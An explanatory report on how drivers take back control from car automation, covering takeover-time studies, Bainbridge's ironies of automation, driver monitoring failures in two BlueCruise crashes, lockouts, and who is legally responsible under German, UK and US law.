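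Practice made the students' successful takeovers smoother but did not make crashes rarer. On the second drive, they braked less hard, with an average maximum of 5.4 m/s² instead of 7.6, and completed their swerve about four seconds sooner. These figures exclude everyone who crashed. There were about eight crashes on the second drive, compared with six on the first.

All the students had also managed two harder takeovers during their training, with only 4.95 and 3 seconds to take over, and nobody crashed. The car had driven itself for less than four minutes each time, so the students were probably still alert and expecting something to happen.

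### Better warnings and earlier notice

Drivers respond somewhat faster to a warning that uses more than one sense. Yoon and colleagues (2019) found that people watching a video took over after 2.42 seconds on average with a visual signal alone, 1.88 seconds with vibration added, and 1.95 seconds with sound, vibration and a visual signal together. The gain of about half a second comes from noticing the request sooner, and would not by itself help the driver understand the road.

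Telling drivers why they must take over might help more. In the UK study, people searched the display for information, although it showed only an instruction to take control. The experienced drivers in Bazilinskyy and colleagues' study were puzzled by requests when they could see nothing wrong, and one wondered whether a motorcyclist had triggered the request. With a message such as "motorway exit" or "camera blocked", drivers would know whether to look for a hazard or simply carry on driving.

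When the boundary is known in advance, the car can also give notice in stages. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) describes a simulator experiment in which 32 people approached a motorway exit. Some received a single request to take over, while others received information, then a warning and finally a command. Those given the staged request looked at the road sooner, responded faster and were better prepared when they took control. They also reported more trust and less mental effort.

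The benefit was greatest for women and for people who waited for the final command before responding. The result for late responders is encouraging because a single request leaves them the least time to prepare. It suggests that they used the earlier messages to prepare before taking over.

If the car asks the driver to take over long before anything happens, she may treat the request as a false alarm or return to what she was doing. J. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with two-stage warnings. Drivers paid more attention to their other task when the stages were nine seconds apart, and they preferred a gap of seven seconds.

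Liang and colleagues propose in their review that takeovers improve as the time budget lengthens, but only up to a point, after which they slowly get worse. They present this as a qualitative pattern that experiments still need to measure. The decline they describe is mostly in comfort and efficiency, so it is a weak reason to keep a time budget short where more time would prevent a crash.

### Budgets that adapt to the driver

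If some drivers need three seconds to take over and others eight, a car could estimate how long its driver will take and time the request accordingly. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) calculate this *adaptive time budget* by adding a takeover buffer to the predicted takeover time.

Researchers tested 57 people, aged 18 to 72, in a simulator. Each person took over nine times, once for each combination of three traffic densities and three levels of a memory task, which involved watching a moving box and pressing a button when its position matched an earlier one. The car drove at 100 km/h and always gave them seven seconds to avoid a collision scene ahead. Nobody crashed, but people in denser traffic braked harder, steered more sharply and felt more at risk.

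Drivers with five or six seconds of buffer left after taking over performed best and were the most satisfied. But the time budget was always seven seconds, so only drivers who took over within one second had a six-second buffer. The result may just mean that drivers who take over quickly are also good at changing lanes. Researchers would have to give slow drivers a longer budget to find out how extra time affects them.

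After each takeover, participants stated how much more or less time they would have liked. Most wanted more than seven seconds, and the slower ones wanted more than the quick ones. The researchers fitted their answers with a straight line:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds.

A driver who takes two seconds would want a budget of about 7.9 seconds, and one who takes six would want about 11.3. Ten seconds would therefore be a little short for the slower driver.

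The proposed rule, which is simpler, adds a buffer of 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if that time is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. As a result, a driver with a predicted time of 2.9 seconds gets a budget of 9.25 seconds, while a slightly slower driver, at 3.1 seconds, gets only 8.40. A smooth formula would avoid this drop.

The adaptive budget matched people's stated preferences better than a fixed seven seconds did, with an average error 13% smaller. That improvement was easy to achieve, because the buffers came from the same people's answers and most of them wanted more than seven seconds. Nobody has yet driven with the adaptive budget. A comparison with a fixed ten seconds would be more useful for judging the UN rule.

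Liang and colleagues intend the adaptive budget mainly for non-urgent situations, which would include a motorway exit on the map. An error in the prediction would matter most for an unusually slow driver. A maker could reduce that danger by using the prediction only to add time to the legal minimum.

### Simulators, real roads and hidden drivers

Simulators let researchers repeat the same emergency safely, but people seem to respond faster on real roads, where the danger is real. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases that Favarò and colleagues (2019) had gathered from four manufacturers. That is less than half the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis. Much of the gap may arise because the drivers on the road were probably test drivers whose job was to watch for trouble. A commuter who is reading can't be expected to respond as quickly.

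Researchers study takeovers on the road without a prototype by using a *Wizard of Oz* design, in which a hidden person drives a car that seems to drive itself. In Shi's experiments, the participant sat in the driver's seat and believed the system was driving, while a second driver controlled the car from the rear. The traffic and the car's motion are real, which makes the set-up more convincing than a simulator. But researchers cannot stage a likely crash on a public road, so these studies provide the least evidence about emergencies.

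Bazilinskyy and colleagues used a hidden driver to study eight professional driving assessors in Dutch traffic jams. The assessors sat in the back of a Renault Espace, behind a partition, with a steering wheel and pedals that did not control the car. A screen showed them the road ahead. The drives averaged 73 minutes, and the group received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests to take over.

The assessors mostly stayed attentive, although they knew they could look away. They kept checking the mirrors and took over 43 times without being asked, for instance because the car had left a large gap that might annoy other drivers. One described his alertness as an occupational habit. The researchers had also asked everyone to talk aloud about the drive, which probably kept their minds on it.

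A licensing authority could use this as a standard of good practice, as Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest, but it is poor evidence of what ordinary buyers will do. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues (2024) found that the longer people new to Level 2 automation used it, the more unrelated things they did and the less uneasy they felt about not watching. If Level 3 users change in the same way, a study of their first hour will overstate how attentive they are later.

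Participants in nearly all these experiments also know that a request is coming. In the adaptive-budget study, it came nine times, each within a minute of the automation starting. A car owner will get used to the request at her motorway exit but may go months without one caused by a fault, and surprise could then make her slower than any participant. But Dillmann and colleagues (2023) and Rydström and colleagues (2023) found that people took over faster as they gained experience on the road, so routine requests may become easier.

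Both the UK study and the one by Portron and colleagues excluded people who wore glasses, which probably makes takeover look easier than it is. Someone who needs one pair for reading and another for driving has to change them before she can see the road properly.

### Whether ten seconds is enough

Average takeover times support the ten-second rule, since almost all of those described here are below five seconds. In an experiment by Melcher and colleagues (2015) that gave drivers ten seconds, takeover times ranged from 1.4 to 6.7 seconds, so even the slowest driver had more than three seconds to spare. If a driver takes too long, the car normally just starts to brake.

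The case against the rule is that a minority of drivers take over slowly, and that the majority who take over quickly may have understood little of what was happening. In the UK study, the slowest driver, who had been reading a magazine, took 24.4 seconds. A few people with nothing to do took as long as 15 seconds. These cases are easy to miss in an average because takeover times are *right-skewed*, meaning that most are short and close together but a few are much longer.

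The Department for Transport says that most participants took over within ten seconds but that some took longer. Its averages allow a rough estimate of how many. For the handheld game at UCL, the mean was 4.58 seconds and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 3.18. Suppose that the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common right-skewed shape in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. The spread σ and centre μ of that curve are

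σ² = ln(1 + 3.18² ÷ 4.58²) ≈ 0.39, and μ = ln(4.58) − σ² ÷ 2 ≈ 1.32.

This implies a median of about 3.8 seconds, close to the measured 3.74, so the shape fits reasonably well. It also implies that about 6% of takeovers lasted longer than ten seconds. The same calculation gives about 6% for the magazine and 2% for the puzzles.

At 6%, drivers would take longer than the countdown to respond to about one request in 17. A commuter who received two requests a day would receive 17 in less than two working weeks. In the UK study, the same people tended to respond slowly whatever they had been doing, so a countdown long enough for the average driver could repeatedly be too short for a particular driver.

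Drivers take longer to regain situational awareness than to start moving the wheel. The Department for Transport cites Lu and colleagues (2017), in which people needed 7 to 20 seconds to perceive the traffic around them adequately after a complex task. It also cites Merat and colleagues (2014), in which drivers took about 40 seconds to regain stable control. By these measures, ten seconds is too short for many people, including some who take over within three seconds.

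If a driver takes too long to respond, the car's stopping manoeuvre still protects her. A driver who takes the wheel early, while a film is still playing and without knowing what is beside her, may switch that protection off. A longer countdown would help her only if she used the extra time to look around. A stricter check before the system hands over control, or a message explaining the request, could help her more than another five seconds.

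Whether ten seconds is enough therefore depends on what the driver has to do next. It is probably enough for most people to resume driving on a clear, straight motorway, but much less likely to be enough for someone who has to merge through dense traffic straight away. Where the boundary is known in advance, giving earlier notice in stages is safer, since it has little downside and helps people who respond late.

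Data from cars in use would show how many drivers are slow to take over more reliably than another simulator study would. Cars approved under the UN rule already record when each takeover request begins, so carmakers could publish how often drivers fail to respond within ten seconds.

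## Supervising a system that may give up without warning

The takeover experiments gave every driver a signal, but a Level 2 driver may get none, because she is responsible for noticing when the feature has reached its limit. For example, above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E does not slow the car for stationary vehicles. Ford chose this limit because the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason would disrupt the traffic behind. The owner's manual does not specifically mention the limit, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). A driver whose car has slowed for traffic all week could reasonably expect it to slow for a broken-down car too.

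Supervision can fail in several ways. The driver may stop watching closely (a loss of *vigilance*), or she may keep watching but no longer follow what the car and the traffic are doing (being *out of the loop*). She may be wrong about which feature is on (*mode confusion*). After years of assistance, she may also have lost some of the skill she needs to take over.

### Bainbridge's argument

All of these except mode confusion appear in Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper that researchers still use as a starting point. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, where an operator sits in a control room and takes over when the automatic controls fail. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

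1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest.
2. The operator's remaining job is to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.
3. Taking over requires practised skill and an up-to-date picture of the process. The skill fades without use, and the picture takes time to build.
4. Nobody can watch closely for long when almost nothing happens.
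5. When the machine does go wrong, the situation is usually abnormal, so the operator needs more skill than average.

Automation leaves people worse prepared for the cases in which they have to take over. Reliability makes this worse, because an operator who rarely has to step in gets less practice and has less reason to watch. Bainbridge therefore suggests that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

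To support the point about the up-to-date picture, she notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A driver who looks up from her phone has a second or two to get a feel for what the car and the traffic are doing.

Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it. For example, a lane-centring feature might hold a car straight as a tyre slowly deflates, until the correction needed exceeds the force the feature can apply. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems "should fail obviously". In the Kia described earlier, a small green indicator turns grey, which is easy to miss.

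Driving differs from the process plants Bainbridge describes mainly in how little time the driver has to respond. She accepts a manual shutdown where the operator can leave the process alone for several minutes while working out what has happened. For failures that develop within seconds, she calls for a reliable automatic response, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the process. A driver approaching a stopped car at 75 mph has only seconds to respond. Applied strictly, her argument counts against any Level 2 feature that runs at speeds its own emergency braking cannot handle.

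### Why attention slips

Bainbridge based her claim about watching on Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s. Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They began to miss more double steps within about half an hour, however motivated they were.

With a good Level 2 feature, the driver rarely sees anything she has to act on, even though a motorway offers more to look at than a dial. Several road studies cited by the NTSB found that drivers do more unrelated things and look away from the road for longer with the feature on than when driving manually. Reagan and colleagues (2025) compared two generations of one maker's system and found that drivers did considerably more unrelated things with the newer one, which steered for longer without interruption. Bainbridge's argument implies this pattern, in which drivers supervise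 a system less attentively when it works better.

These studies do not show how much of the inattention is involuntary, though. A driver whose mind wanders while she looks at the road loses attention involuntarily, as Mackworth's observers did. A driver who picks up her phone has judged the risk acceptable, as the operator of the Uber test car in Tempe presumably did when she streamed a television programme. An alarm can bring back a wandering mind, but a driver who chose to look away may do so again once the alarm stops.

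### Watching without understanding

A driver can also be out of the loop with her eyes on the road. In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that advised them or made decisions for them. The amount of help varied from none to full automation. When the system failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to make decisions on their own.

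Endsley and Kiris also measured situational awareness. People with more automation perceived the information about as well as the others but understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from working on a problem to watching the automation work on it. A driver in that state could report that the car ahead had its brake lights on without having considered how to respond.

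Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) examined 18 experiments and found that as automation did more, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. Unlike a collision warning, a Level 2 feature crosses that boundary, because it chooses how to steer and brake. Most of the experiments simulated professional work such as process control, so the exact boundary for drivers is less certain.

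### Knowing which feature is on

Mode confusion arises when one set of controls and displays serves several modes that behave differently. The person's actions make sense for the mode she thinks is on, so nothing feels wrong to her.

The best-known evidence comes from aviation. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into a mountainside near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The most widely accepted explanation is that the pilots meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode, in which the same entry commanded a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, several times steeper than they intended.

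Cars now allow similar errors. BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 feature, has a hands-free mode and a hands-on mode. If the driver accelerates above 80 mph in hands-free mode, the car automatically switches to hands-on mode and changes an icon on the display. In the San Antonio crash discussed below, the NTSB found that the car had switched several times between manual driving, adaptive cruise control and BlueCruise in about ten minutes of the trip. It did not attribute the crash to mode confusion, and the evidence that mode confusion causes car crashes is much weaker than the evidence on inattention.

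A driver may also know which feature is on but be wrong about what it can do. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed owners of three makers' Level 2 systems, all of which require constant supervision. The share of owners who were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across makers. Owners who were more comfortable doing so also reported doing more unrelated things at the wheel.

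### How much skill drivers lose

Bainbridge's premise about fading skill is the easiest to challenge. In a Boeing 747 simulator, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots who had flown mostly on autopilot for years. Their hand flying and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument.

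If driving is similar, a commuter will not forget how to steer, especially as she still drives on streets at either end of the motorway. Her judgement of gaps and of other drivers' intentions may fade more easily, although Casner and colleagues' results for pilots are only indirect evidence of that. Newer drivers are a greater concern. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Someone who learns to drive in a car with lane centring could lack driving skills in the same way.

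Bainbridge proposes scheduling practice, either as a short period of manual control in each shift or as time in a simulator. A driver can leave the feature off for part of the trip, and if it is often unavailable, she gets practice because she has to drive manually. This maintains ordinary driving skill, but neither manual commuting nor supervision gives her much practice at swerving around a stopped car at 70 mph, and few drivers ever train for emergencies in a simulator as airline pilots do.

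Assistance might also leave a driver fresher and so better able to respond. The World Road Association (PIARC) accepts in *Automation and Human Factors* that automation can prevent overload, but warns that too much leaves people bored and under-loaded. Assistance might therefore help in a tiring traffic jam and do harm on an empty motorway at night. In the experiment by Portron and colleagues described earlier, drowsiness rose steadily the longer the car drove itself, but no comparison group drove manually for an hour, so it is unclear how much the automation contributed.

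Loss of skill is the weak part of Bainbridge's argument when it is applied to cars. The rest still holds, because attention can start to lapse within half an hour, in expert drivers as well as novices.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) tested whether making drivers look at the road is enough to overcome inattention. On a closed track, 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for about 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond.

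Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Victor and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch of expectations, in which the drivers saw the object but did not realise in time that they had to act themselves.

With only 76 drivers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. Some drivers may have judged the bag harmless or trusted that the test track staff wouldn't let them get hurt. But even a much lower rate would be worrying in a car whose safety depends on the driver's response, and a system that checks only hands and eyes would have rated these drivers as engaged.

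### Checking the driver's hands and eyes

Cars monitor the driver mainly with a torque sensor in the steering column, which detects the small forces her hands apply to the wheel, and a camera, which tracks the direction of her eyes and head.

Torque is a weak sign of attention, because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading, or hang a weight on it. The sensor can also miss a light grip. In a road study by Mueller and colleagues (2025), drivers using a feature that relied on torque received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. A warning does little by itself. In the Williston crash, described earlier, Tesla's sensor detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds in the 37 minutes Autopilot was on.

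UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets the rules for Level 2 systems in many countries outside the United States, requires cars to monitor both hands and eyes. UNECE, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, calls these products "driver control assistance systems". Above 10 km/h, the latest permitted timing for a driver who looks away is:

- after 5 seconds, a visual request to look at the road, normally with a sound or vibration as well;
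- 3 seconds later, a more intense request, which must include a sound or vibration;
- 5 seconds after that, an instruction to take control of the car at once;
- 10 seconds after the first intensified request, the start of an automatic stop.

A driver who never looks up could therefore travel for 18 seconds, or 650 metres at 130 km/h, before the car begins to stop. The timing for hands is looser, and a driver who takes them off the wheel while watching the road may go 10 seconds without a request to put them back.

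The sequence deals with the driver's lapses, but the driver also needs to know when the system reaches its limits. Regulation 171 requires the system to "aim to" detect its own limits, to alert the driver immediately when it detects that it has exceeded one, and to give appropriate notice when it detects one ahead. The regulation sets no minimum number of seconds for that notice and doesn't require the system to detect every limit. If the system can't detect one, the manufacturer has to document this and satisfy the approval authority that the car is still safe. The driver may then be the only one who can notice that limit.

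The regulation also requires the system to withdraw in a way the driver can control, and gives the example of not ending steering assistance while her hands are off the wheel. When she switches the system off, another continuous feature must not start in its place, which removes one source of mode confusion.

UNECE acknowledges in the introduction that driver monitoring cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement. Victor and colleagues' drivers would have passed its checks.

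### The two BlueCruise crashes

Two crashes in early 2024 showed that drivers can also pass a camera's checks without paying attention to the road. Both involved a 2022 Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hands-free at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact in either crash.

In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford was travelling at about 75 mph in a 70 mph zone when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. Moments before, another car had swerved out of the lane to avoid the Honda, much as the lead vehicle had in Victor and colleagues' experiment. The Ford's driver was following navigation directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each glance he looked back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

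He spent four of those five seconds looking at the screen, yet the monitoring system rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence. Ford had set it to give an alert after the driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. A driver could look down for 4.8 seconds, up for 0.2, and repeat indefinitely without an alert. At 75 mph, the car would cover about 160 metres during each look down.

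The driver received two alerts in the 30 seconds before the crash, the second eight seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of those 30 seconds.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, sets a stricter standard for its top ratings. The table compares that standard with Ford's settings and the minimum in the 2024 text of Regulation 171.

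| | 2022 Mustang Mach-E | UN Regulation 171 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert during one long look away | 5 s | 5 s at the latest | 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Maker must have a strategy, but no figure set | Alert after 10 s in total within 30 s |
| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 s | At least 0.2 s, depending on the situation | 2 s |

The rule on repeated looks would probably have produced a third alert in San Antonio. It is less clear whether that alert would have helped, because the driver was looking at the screen about three seconds after the second one.

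The Philadelphia crash exposed a different weakness. A driver impaired by alcohol, and possibly cannabis, was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit when she hit two stationary cars, killing their drivers. The monitoring data showed her looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds, but a camera image taken two seconds before the crash showed a rectangular object, probably a phone, in her hand at the top of the steering wheel.

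Investigators sat a man in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone held between his eyes and the road. The system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield" whether the phone was upright or sideways. The camera on the steering column could capture his eyes but not the phone. The system was not designed to detect drunkenness either.

BlueCruise had some of the safeguards that the NTSB had asked other carmakers to adopt after earlier crashes. Its hands-free mode works only on mapped motorways, and Ford used a camera to monitor drivers instead of relying on steering-wheel torque. But the NTSB faulted Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while BlueCruise was running, and for letting them leave a speed-limiting feature off or set it to 20 mph above the limit. It asked Ford to correct these problems in new cars and to make the monitoring count repeated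 glances and recognise phones in the line of sight. It also asked NHTSA to require such monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 features.

Better monitoring would not have removed every cause. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current emergency braking to respond to a stationary car at such speeds in the dark. Each driver was therefore relying on a car that was unlikely to stop for the hazard ahead, which the drivers in front had avoided only by swerving at the last moment.

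### Hands-free driving under the UN rules

The 2024 text of Regulation 171 requires the driver's hands to be on the wheel. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted further amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. The new rules allow hands-off driving on motorways and let the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation in Brussels, had objected to the draft in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026).

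ETSC mainly argues that looking towards the road does not guarantee readiness to act. Victor and colleagues' evidence supports this, but it also weakens the case for the old hands-on rule, because their drivers had their hands on the wheel and some still crashed. Hands on the wheel do save a little time once a driver decides to act. They also give the car a second signal to check besides gaze, which was the only one it checked in the Philadelphia crash.

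GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* records that China and Norway asked in January 2026 whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the group drafting the amendments replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to correct safety deficiencies. Norway welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but had reservations about bringing assistance so close to automated driving. The question about evidence was a good one, because each extension gives the supervising driver less to do but leaves her just as responsible for doing it.

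### Ratings and crash data

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, rates the safeguards on Level 2 features. To be rated good, a system must monitor the driver's gaze and hands, among other things. In the first round, in March 2024, IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal and one acceptable. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* notes that no system did well in every category, but at least one did well in each. Makers therefore already had the technology to fix most of the faults.

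McClallen (2024), in the Michigan Star, lists the Mustang Mach-E among the cars with poor ratings, whereas the NTSB says IIHS rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other makers' systems. Both may be right, because a system could beat most of its rivals in that round and still rate poorly. The ratings measure how well a car guards against inattention, and IIHS has not yet shown that cars with better ratings crash less.

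IIHS has looked for a safety benefit from Level 2 features and has not found one. Cicchino (2024) compared Nissan Rogues and BMWs that had these features with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance systems, such as automatic emergency braking. After she controlled for factors such as headlights and visibility, the cars with Level 2 features did not have lower crash rates.

This comparison avoids the selection effect described earlier because it covers all the miles each car drove, not just the easy ones with the feature on. For the same reason, it can miss a modest effect in either direction. If drivers used the feature for a tenth of their miles and it cut crashes on those miles by a fifth, the overall rate would fall by only 2%. The cars also dated from 2013 to 2019, so the comparison provides little evidence about hands-free systems.

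The American crash reports that makers must file with NHTSA do not fill this gap. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total for Level 2. Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, while many other makers learn of crashes by chance. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes, so the counts cannot show which system is safest.

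### Whether a lockout helps

If alerts don't regain the driver's attention, the car can lock the driver out of the feature. Regulation 171 requires a lockout for the rest of the trip once prolonged inattention has made the car begin more than one automatic stop. That is a very late threshold, though makers may set an earlier one. The IIHS test protocol also checks whether the car locks out a driver who ignores the alerts.

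The obvious objection is that a lockout takes assistance away from the driver who has just shown that she needs it. Whether she is safer without it depends on how much more attention she pays when she has to drive. An invented example makes the trade-off clearer. Give an attentive driver a crash risk of 1, with or without assistance, and an inattentive driver a risk of 5 with assistance and 10 without. If she is inattentive for 40% of the time with the feature on, her average risk is

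0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6.

After a lockout, if she is inattentive for a share x of the time, it is

(1 − x) × 1 + x × 10 = 1 + 9x.

The lockout makes the driver safer only if she is then inattentive less than about 18% of the time. If she had been texting because the car was steering, she might well put the phone away, reducing her inattention to 10% and her risk to 1.9. If she keeps texting for a quarter of the time, her risk rises to 3.25.

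The road studies suggest that the first response is common, since drivers do fewer unrelated things when they drive manually. That is less reassuring when the driver is drunk or exhausted, because she remains impaired with the feature off. In Philadelphia, a lockout might have made the driver put down the phone, but she would still have been driving drunk. When a driver is impaired, bringing the car to a safe stop is better than returning the steering to her.

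The timing of a lockout matters as much as its length. If the car stops steering while the driver is looking at her lap, the penalty becomes a hazard. It would be safer for the car to keep steering until she is holding the wheel and watching the road, or until it has stopped, and only then refuse to start the feature again. The lockout would then be an ordinary refusal to engage, because the driver would already be in control.

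Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing similar drivers with and without lockouts, so it is uncertain how well lockouts work as a deterrent. A penalty that ends when the driver restarts the car, as with Super Cruise, may deter her less than Tesla's week-long suspension, but a longer penalty gives her a stronger reason to fool the sensor.

Makers can also design the assistance so that the driver's attention is less likely to drift. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that drivers stayed more engaged when the system let them share the steering, though lane centring was less precise. Sharing the steering lets drivers feel that their input is needed. This works only if their hands are on the wheel, so hands-free systems cannot offer this benefit.

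## Who is responsible before, during and after the handover

Suppose the commuter's car hits a van while her traffic-jam feature is on. A crash investigator, a prosecutor, an insurer and a neighbour may all ask whether she was responsible, and each may mean something different. The investigator wants to know whether driving was her task at that moment. The prosecutor wants to know whether she committed a crime, and the insurer wants to know who has to pay for the van. The neighbour wants to know whether she is morally to blame, regardless of the law.

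Legal liability often differs from moral blame. A car's owner may have to pay for a crash she did nothing to cause, and a driver who reads her messages at 70 mph may deserve blame even if she arrives safely.

SAE International's levels only divide the driving task between the driver and the system. SAE describes them as "technical rather than legal" and discourages engineers from using the word "control" loosely, because "control", "actual physical control" and "ability to control" can have distinct meanings in law. National and state laws determine who is guilty and who pays.

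### Germany: the user is still the driver

Germany adopted its rules for Level 3 in 2017. Sections 1a and 1b of the Road Traffic Act, which the legal publisher Haufe reproduces in *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*, treat a person who switches on a Level 3 feature as the driver, even while she is not steering. She may turn away from the traffic but has to stay receptive enough to take over at any time. She must take over without delay if the system prompts her to. She must also take over if she recognises, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for the feature's intended use no longer hold.

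The Act requires the system to leave "sufficient" time but does not give a number of seconds. A Bundestag paper explains that "without delay" means without culpable hesitation, which a court has to judge case by case. vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, criticised the draft law in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2016) for defining neither a timely request nor the intended use. The UN regulation's ten-second minimum has since partly settled what counts as a timely request. But it limits how soon the car may start its stopping manoeuvre, and a careful driver may have to react sooner.

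Compensation follows older rules, set out in *Autonomes Fahren*, a paper from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026). The keeper of the car, usually its owner, is liable for damage caused by its operation even if nobody was at fault. Force majeure is an exception, but it does not normally include software failures. The driver is also liable unless she can prove that she took due care. Victims can claim directly from the insurer. When an automated driving function causes the damage, the law doubles the maximum compensation for personal injury to €10 million.

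A victim can therefore get compensation without showing whether the driver or the software made the mistake. That dispute is then between the insurer and the manufacturer. According to the research service, insurers often fail to recover their money because they have to prove a specific breach of duty and have limited access to the car's data. A new EU directive on product liability should help because it treats software as a product and eases the burden of proof in technically complex cases. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

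The research service also describes a bill that changes the Road Traffic Act's term "highly or fully automated" driving to "automated" driving. The Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) records the upper house's consent on 8 May.

### The UK: a user with immunity

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a new legal role, the *user-in-charge*, for the person in the driver's seat. Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), she has this role when an authorised feature is on and she is in a position to control the car but is not controlling it. While she has the role, she commits no offence through how the car drives. A company called the *authorised self-driving entity* is responsible for how the car drives, as the law firm Shakespeare Martineau explains in *Automated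 Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*.

PACTS (2024), a charity that advises the UK Parliament on transport safety, lists roadworthiness, maintenance and resuming control when notified among the duties the user keeps despite the immunity. The immunity does not cover a driver's condition or qualifications, so the user can still commit an offence by being drunk or unlicensed. Failing to pay a toll, or choosing to walk away from a car that has stopped where it should not have, can also be an offence.

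The driver's immunity ends with the *transition period*, the time she has to respond to a takeover request. The car must have issued the request in the way its authorisation requires, so a request she could not have seen or heard should not count against her. If she has not taken over by the end of the period, the law treats her much like any other driver who was not paying attention to the road, but it does not treat her as having caused anything the car did by itself.

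In court, the user has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the transition period had not ended. This could be difficult, because the evidence is in the car's data and the manufacturer can interpret it more easily than she can. A driver in a German civil case faces a similar problem when she has to prove that she took due care.

The Act became law in May 2024, but its user-in-charge provisions did not take effect then. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, nobody can claim the immunity yet.

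A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. But the insurer owes nothing to the person in charge if the crash was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car drive itself when that was inappropriate.

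### American states: three different operators

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle safety, while the states make most of the rules on driving, insurance and compensation. About half the states had laws on automated vehicles by the end of 2024, and those laws differ even on who is operating the car.

Florida's traffic law treats the automated driving system as the operator while it is on. A 2017 Texas law instead named the system's owner as the operator, but it is arguable whether a person who buys a car also owns the system in that sense. In California, the operator is the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is sitting there, whoever switched the system on.

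These definitions mainly determine who has broken a traffic rule, not who pays damages. An injured person can generally sue the driver for negligence and the manufacturer for a defective product, and a jury may divide the fault between them. A Level 3 user in Florida might therefore avoid a traffic ticket but still have to defend a civil claim.

### One drive, six possible crashes

The table applies the SAE roles and the German and British rules to the commuter's traffic-jam feature. The legal entries are interpretations of the statutes, not court decisions. The British column assumes that the Act is in force and the feature is authorised.

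| When the crash happens | Whose task under SAE | Germany: is she at fault? | UK: can she be guilty over the driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is driving, with no request | System | Normally not | No |
| Three seconds after a takeover request | System, until she takes over | Only if she hesitated without good reason | No |
| Just after she has taken over | Hers | If she drove without due care | If her driving fell below a careful driver's |
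| After a refusal to engage | Hers | Ordinary rules | Ordinary rules |
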